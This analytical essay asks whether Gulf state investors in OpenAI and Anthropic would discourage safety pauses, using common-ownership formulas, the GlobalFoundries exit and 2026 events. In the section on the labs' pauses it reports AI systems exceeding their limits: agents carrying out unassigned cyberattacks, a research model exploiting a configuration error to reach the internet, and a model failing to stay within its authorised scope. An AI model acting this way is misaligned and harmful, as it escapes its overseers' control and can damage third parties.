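With a common owner, the first lab would value a dollar earned by its rival at about four cents. In the rule for pausing, suppose the lab's commercial loss is 8, of which 6 is profit that moves to the rival. Counting four percent of that profit as a gain reduces the lab's loss by about 0.24, to 7.76. That could tip a very close decision towards a pause.

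Anthropic's founders have far more votes than their shares alone would give them. They hold about 22% of the Class A shares, according to the holdings listed by Financial Express, and about 61% of the general votes. Take Class A as the whole company, treat the founders as a single owner, and measure control by votes. The investor's 2% of the shares carries 1% of the votes, and 76 other owners hold 1% of the shares and 0.5% of the votes each:

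$$\lambda_{12}=\frac{0.01\times0.02}{0.61\times0.22+0.01\times0.02+76\times0.005\times0.01}=\frac{0.0002}{0.1382}\approx0.0014$$

The answer depends on the assumptions, but it stays small.

| Assumptions | λ | Cut in the lab's loss if the rival gains 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No founders, votes in proportion to shares | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Founders act as one owner with 22% of the shares | 0.0014 | 0.009 |
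| The same, but counting non-voting shares too | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Founders with 22% act as seven separate owners | 0.009 | 0.05 |

The third row is closest to Anthropic's actual ownership. Freedom Bunker counts about 13.2 billion shares after the IPO, which gives the founders nearly 13% of the company. The row is for a hypothetical investor who owns 2% of the whole company, all in Class A shares.

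None of the rows includes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors. Adding it would not change λ, because it has no claim on either lab's profits and would reduce everyone else's control in the same proportion. The formula does not account for what its directors want. The sums also leave out other investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic, such as Nvidia.

A small λ limits both the harm and the good a common owner can do. Competition regulators worry that an investor with shares in several rivals will get them to compete less and charge more. With a λ of 0.004, Anthropic's managers would have almost no reason to raise prices to benefit MGX's stake in OpenAI.

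There is less comfort in this when the investor wants something other than profit. A common owner with 2% of the rival receives only two cents of each dollar the rival earns, but a government bears the whole of its own strategic loss. If the formula is extended to cover that loss, the influence weight becomes the investor's control divided by the same denominator:

$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{\sum_i\gamma_{i1}\beta_{i1}}=\frac{0.01}{0.1382}\approx0.07$$

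That is fifty times λ. It is slightly above the 0.067 that stopped the pause when S was 30, but well below the 0.4 needed to stop it when S was 5.

The extended formula almost certainly overstates α at Anthropic, because it gives every voter some influence. Founders with 61% of the votes can ignore all the others, and if they do, a 1% vote has no effect. In *A Nash in Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition*, Vravosinos (2023) says that Salop and O'Brien's model has "important deficiencies" and replaces it with one in which shareholders bargain over what the firm does.

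### The evidence from airlines

The best-known test of common ownership looked at American airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, applied Salop and O'Brien's framework to the stakes that large fund managers held in several airlines at once. They linked more common ownership to higher fares. Their measure starts from the usual index of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, and adds a term for each pair of rivals:

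$$\sum_j s_j^2+\sum_{j\neq k}\lambda_{jk}\,s_j s_k$$

where *s* is a firm's market share. With two firms that each have half the market, the usual index is 0.5. A λ of 0.04 in both directions raises it to 0.52, and a λ of 0.004 raises it to only 0.502.

The airline study mattered because no fund manager controlled an airline. If small stakes in rivals do soften competition, they might also slow a race between labs. But Daniel O'Brien, who helped to devise the framework it used, became one of the study's critics. He and Keith Waehrer found that the method has "a significant risk" of a false positive, according to Bates White, the consulting firm where both were partners.

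One difficulty is that the measure includes market shares, which respond to the same things that move prices. If a new factory opens in a city, fares may rise because more people want to fly there, and one airline may win most of the new passengers. The measure and the fares then change together even though no shareholder did anything to cause it.

O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, adds that economists haven't settled how ownership turns into control. NYSBA's *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019), a set of slides for lawyers, notes that how to measure control is also unsettled. This matters more for labs than for airlines, since Anthropic has its founders and trust, OpenAI has its foundation, and SpaceX has Musk. Even if the airline result is right, it is probably weak evidence about companies whose outside investors have so few votes.

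MGX may not see the labs as close rivals. According to Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi's MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities*, it thinks OpenAI is strongest with consumers and Anthropic with businesses. If that is right, fewer customers would switch labs during a pause, so MGX would recover less through its shares in other labs, but the pausing lab would also lose less.

MGX has stakes in the labs' suppliers as well as in the labs. At the October meeting its board noted that SpaceX's revenue from leasing computing capacity was growing quickly, according to WAM. MGX also has a share of Aligned's data centres. A lab that stops training needs fewer chips, so a pause at a lab that rents from one of these companies would hurt MGX as an investor in both the lab and its supplier. MGX's stakes in suppliers therefore offset part of the benefit of owning stakes in rival labs.

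### The chipmaker that dropped out

GlobalFoundries makes chips that other companies design. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology in nanometres, and smaller numbers generally mean faster, more efficient chips that cost more to develop. On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries, which Mubadala owned, stopped all work on its 7-nanometre technology and nearly all its research on the two generations after that.

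GlobalFoundries was close to having a 7-nanometre product when it stopped development. Customers' first designs were due to be ready for production in the last quarter of the year, according to *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018). Gary Patton, the chief technology officer, told Shilov and Cutress that the reasons for stopping were commercial and financial, not technical.

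Mubadala had spent well over $20 billion on GlobalFoundries in ten years. Sales had grown from $4.1 billion in 2013 to $6.2 billion in 2017, but the company had not made a profit under the chief executive of those years. It had one advanced factory, which was too small to spread the development costs over enough chips, and competing with Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC would have cost another $10 billion to $15 billion. It also couldn't stop after developing 7-nanometre chips, because customers would have wanted to know that 5 and 3 nanometres were coming.

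Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, told Bloomberg that year that the shift over the previous couple of years had been towards selling holdings, "not with a view to cash out but with a view to reinvest". He now also sits on MGX's board.

GlobalFoundries cut about 5% of its staff, or 900 jobs according to Eurofound. It moved money into improving its older 14- and 12-nanometre technology and into specialised chips, such as those for radio and 5G. In *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the "Bleeding Edge"*, Patton defended the decision to Moore and said the company would probably sell the two costly machines it had installed for printing the finest circuits. He said about three-quarters of the chip market would still use 12 nanometres or larger in 2022.

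After GlobalFoundries halted 7-nanometre development, Intel, TSMC and Samsung were still developing the most advanced chips, as OC3D's *Globalfoundries halts 7nm developments* noted. AMD, GlobalFoundries' main customer, had already designed its first 7-nanometre product for TSMC to manufacture.

The rule for pausing gives a rough idea of what Abu Dhabi thought the technology was worth. With a single state owner, assume that α was 1. There was no safety benefit, so B was 0, and the company would stop only if

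$$0>L+S\qquad\text{or}\qquad S<-L$$

L was negative because stopping saved the $10 billion to $15 billion of new investment, minus whatever profit Mubadala expected from it. If Mubadala expected any profit, Abu Dhabi must have valued its place in the race at less than $15 billion, which is low for a government that had already spent more than $20 billion to get there.

The most important difference is that GlobalFoundries stopped to save money, while a frontier lab that pauses for safety usually loses money. Mubadala accepted losing a strategic position when keeping it was expensive, but that doesn't show it would accept a commercial loss to prevent an accident.

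Mubadala could also end the spending, which MGX can't do with 1% or 2% of a lab. GlobalFoundries left for good, but a lab that pauses expects to resume. It therefore has to keep its engineers and computing capacity, and it needs investors who will keep paying for both.

Abu Dhabi's view of technology may have changed since 2018 too. Sheikh Tahnoon later spent years lobbying Washington for advanced chips that the UAE can't make for itself. Its leaders could reasonably conclude that leaving the chip race made them more dependent on others, and be less willing to let the same thing happen with AI.

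GlobalFoundries was also behind its competitors when it stopped. AnandTech's *What's Next for GlobalFoundries?* (2018) judged that its chances against Samsung and TSMC were too poor for its owner to take the risk. An investor gives up less when a trailing company stops than when a leading lab does. The case is therefore a better guide to how Abu Dhabi would react if a lab that was losing money and falling behind stopped than if Anthropic or OpenAI paused while ahead.

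## What did state investors do in 2026, during the labs' pauses and the Iran war?

Abu Dhabi accepted a halt at GlobalFoundries that saved it money. In 2026 the labs, in which Gulf governments owned shares, slowed down several times at some cost to themselves. The war with Iran that year also gave those governments a reason to bring their money home.

### The labs' pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of its newest models' reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are the simulated tasks and computer systems on which a model practises.

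Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He worried that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had assigned them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted outside evaluators to work inside each lab with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He did not ask anyone to stop training. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

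OpenAI paused again later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

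The table sets each event beside a later move by a state-linked investor or a Gulf official.

| 2026 | Pause, delay or call for one | A later move from the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI halts some training for two weeks | HUMAIN plans a global venture capital fund (3 September) |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses its paused training environments | MGX buys more Anthropic shares in the IPO (November) |
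| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower frontier | The UAE's AI minister warns against too much focus on regulation (21 September) |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | UAE funds discuss investing up to $10 billion in OpenAI (6 October) |
| 28 September | OpenAI is reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | MGX's board praises the companies "setting the pace in AI development" (19 October) |
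| By 6 October | OpenAI puts off its IPO until at least 2027, citing safety work | UAE investors join its funding round (early November) |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | – |

State investors' moves after the pauses were not necessarily reactions to them. HUMAIN would probably have planned its fund anyway, and MGX had been buying Anthropic shares since before any of the pauses.

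### What Emirati officials think of slowing down

"Nobody is going to slow down," Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, said on 6 October, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). He was making a prediction and did not say whether he would welcome a slowdown. He wanted independent bodies to test frontier models because he thought developers should not be the only judges of their models' safety. This proposal is close to Amodei's first step. An evaluator with real access might also find a reason for a lab to pause.

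Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, went further, telling CNBC that the UAE would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop, according to Al Bayan's Arabic article *عمر العلماء*. He thought people had greatly exaggerated what the systems involved in the labs' recent breaches could do. He also complained that calling these firms "labs" makes them sound like charities working for the public good, when they are businesses that governments should hold to account.

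On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, Al Olama said that too much attention to regulation can hide AI's practical benefits. He said the UAE was "focused and fixated" on having better access to technology than other countries, according to Khaleej Times' *Excessive focus on AI regulation can overshadow its practical benefits* (2026). A government with that aim would lose something if new models were delayed, so its strategic loss, S, would be above zero.

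When asked in October about slowing AI down, he replied, "That train has left the station," citing President Trump's determination to beat China (Khaleej Times, *'No $ sign on human life'*, 2026). He took Washington's position as given and did not describe a separate Emirati interest in speed. If Washington changed its position, the UAE might follow, especially since it relies on the United States for chips and protection.

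The UAE has reason to fear an AI accident because of Al Olama's own plans. The government wants AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to deliver half of federal services within two years. It has excluded about 30% of its services from automation because mistakes in them would do too much harm. In The National's *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026), he warned that if an AI system escaped its test environment and hurt people, public trust would take a long time to return. A pause that prevented such an accident would help his programme, and S could then be negative. But he has not drawn that conclusion in public.

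Al Bannai's account of the UAE's own models also suggests that S is modest. He runs the Advanced Technology Research Council, whose institute develops the Falcon models. The institute first competed with the largest language models, then moved to smaller, specialised ones, some with only 90 million parameters, or weights. He said 70% to 80% of what businesses need does not require an extremely large model. Those businesses could cope with a late frontier release. He also said a country that can't control a model's weights is a "hostage" to its supplier, which is a reason for a country to want good models of its own.

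These officials do not run MGX. They also speak only for the UAE, and their views are a poor guide to what the Saudi or Qatari government would want.

### New money after the pauses

Five days after OpenAI resumed training, and before it told the public, Bloomberg reported that several UAE funds, including MGX, might help anchor its new funding round and had discussed investing up to $10 billion in total (Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round*). Ten billion dollars would be a third of what OpenAI was then seeking, three months of its forecast cash burn for 2027, and five times the $2 billion in the earlier example of MGX's leverage. If the funds act together, their refusal to invest would hurt OpenAI far more than MGX's alone.

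State investors joined OpenAI's new funding round. Two investors said that MGX and SoftBank had taken part, according to Arab48's *تمويل جديد لـ"أوبن إيه آي" بقيمة 11 مليار دولار* (2026). Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that a group of UAE investors joined. Neither article gives the amount they invested. The UAE group probably hadn't paid the full $10 billion by 6 November, since the first instalment totalled only $11 billion and included money from the American firms Coatue and T. Rowe Price.

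A fund that wanted to punish OpenAI for its pauses could have stayed out and given the same reasons as other investors, who were refusing over the price and the company's losses. The UAE funds instead invested after OpenAI had cut its valuation by about 11%. That is close to the discount in the earlier example, in which a government turns down cheap shares to discourage the next pause. The UAE funds' decision to buy counts a little against the idea that they punish restraint.

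UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's crown prince met Altman on 2 November. The commercial agreements of that day may have given the investors another reason to overlook a short pause.

MGX's purchase in the Anthropic IPO is harder to interpret. According to Varghese, MGX's spokesperson told Bloomberg that investing over several rounds had kept its average purchase price attractive, which is an ordinary investor's reason. But Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own and would slow down further only if the whole industry did. An investor who disliked pauses could have found that reassuring. MGX bought before Anthropic announced its six-week delay, so the purchase can't have been a reaction to it.

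MGX's board statements changed little over the year. In February its chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, spoke of the "AI-enabled acceleration of economic growth". In October, according to WAM, he wrote of the need to "responsibly harness" AI. The October statement does not mention the pauses, although OpenAI had stopped training its best models a few weeks before the board met.

### What silence can show

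The pauses were too short to cost an investor much. By the formula for delayed returns, an investor that requires a 20% annual return loses about 0.5% of its stake's value in an eleven-day pause. OpenAI's asking price fell about twenty times as much that autumn. Even if MGX strongly opposed long pauses, it would have had no reason to complain about one this short.

The funds also didn't need to object in public, because they were negotiating with OpenAI in private. Altman told Time that "it is a good time to slow down" and suggested that the leading labs might soon announce a pact (*AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives*, Khaleej Times, 2026). A pact would have cost MGX more than a pause at one lab, so October was a good time to press OpenAI. Ludlow and colleagues mention no conditions about the pace of research, but they might not have known about a private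 request.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that state investors make labs less willing to pause. If they do, they would probably do it quietly, so the chance of public silence might be 90%. If they don't, it might be 97%. These figures are invented. After observing silence, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.90}{0.5\times0.90+0.5\times0.97}\approx 0.48$$

Silence lowers the estimate by only two percentage points. The pauses are slightly better evidence, because they happened while MGX owned shares in both companies. State ownership evidently did not prevent a two-week pause. No public record could show whether the labs would have paused longer without it.

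### Did the war bring the money home?

A government at war may need its savings for weapons, repairs and lost income. If it ordered its funds to stop investing abroad, an American lab could lose part of its next funding round because of a crisis unrelated to AI. Western governments worried that Gulf investment would fall sharply. By June, a Fortune headline linked from Hancock's article said the opposite had happened.

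For AI, the funds' purchases support that headline. MGX joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. Darasha's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that the Qatar Investment Authority also joined, though Anthropic had not named it among its significant investors. The Qatari fund manages more than $580 billion. In July MGX closed Fund I above its target. But some of that money may have been promised before the war, because the board was already welcoming new foreign commitments in February.

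Mubadala stayed invested in the United States. In August, 44% of its portfolio was there, including more than 80 direct investments (Fitzgerald 2026, *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests*). In November, Semafor gave the same percentage for North America (cited in Stanciuc 2026, *Mubadala CEO*). These figures can't show whether Mubadala bought more during the war, but they make a large, hurried sale of American assets unlikely, unless it sold assets elsewhere just as fast.

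In September, HUMAIN was also planning its global venture capital fund while strengthening the defences of its data centres at home, according to Martin (2026), in *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*. Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its economy by the end of the decade, and the UAE wants 40% by 2031. Governments with such targets would probably cut other foreign investments before AI, so the AI deals can't show whether Gulf investment as a whole rose.

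Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive and a member of MGX's board, told Semafor in November that access to capital was acceptable, energy was not a worry, and the biggest problem was getting enough computing power. He also expected an AI winter, a period of lower investment, though possibly "a nice pleasant winter". MGX bought Anthropic shares that same week, and an investor that buys while expecting a downturn is unlikely to panic over a six-week delay.

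### Data centres within range of Iran

The war did change plans for the data centres. Reuters' sources expected 80% of the Abu Dhabi project's planned capacity to be spread over several sites. In Khaleej Times' *UAE AI minister Al Olama sees industry consolidating* (2026), Al Olama said the conflict had affected some plans, "not in a negative way", and that the UAE was "doubling down" on building data centres. He said it would treat them as critical infrastructure and protect them during conflicts.

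Spreading the machines out makes them harder to destroy in one attack, but it also makes a pause harder to check. American inspectors would have to visit several sites instead of one, and the operator could more easily move a training run between them. Critical-infrastructure status might also make checking harder by letting the UAE restrict foreigners' access for security reasons, but the UAE has not published the standards.

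The war may have made Emirati officials more willing to accept such inspections. EnterpriseAM reports that the future of American military bases in the UAE has become more important since the fighting began. A government that relies on American forces against Iran can't easily refuse an American request about its data centres, though American officials might be just as reluctant to quarrel with a wartime partner over a pause.

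The war affected the Gulf's construction plans but, as far as the 2026 deals show, not the labs' funding. A longer war, or one that did more damage to oil exports, could still force the sovereign funds to sell. OpenAI would be more exposed than Anthropic.

### What evidence would settle it

A state fund refusing to join a funding round after a long pause would be much more informative than anything that happened in 2026. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fund would refuse 30% of the time if it wanted to discourage pauses and 10% of the time if it didn't. A refusal would then raise a 50% estimate that the fund wanted to discourage pauses to 75%. What other investors did would matter too.

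| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| After a six-month pause, a state fund refuses the next round while private investors buy at the same price | State investors weaken restraint |
| After the same pause, private investors refuse too | Very little, since the price or the losses could explain both |
| After the same pause, the state fund invests on ordinary terms | State investors tolerate restraint |
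| Internal messages show managers dropping a pause for fear of losing state money | State investors weaken restraint, even if none of them had objected |
| Only the state fund's contract ties payments to the release of the next model | The state fund wants speed more than other investors do |
| A Gulf government backs a long pause that Washington opposes | S is negative for that government |

Anthropic's current delay is a weak test because the company has little need for new money. A pause at OpenAI would be a better test because that company still has to fill its funding round. If OpenAI paused for several months before its planned listing, Emirati investors would have to decide whether to keep funding it.
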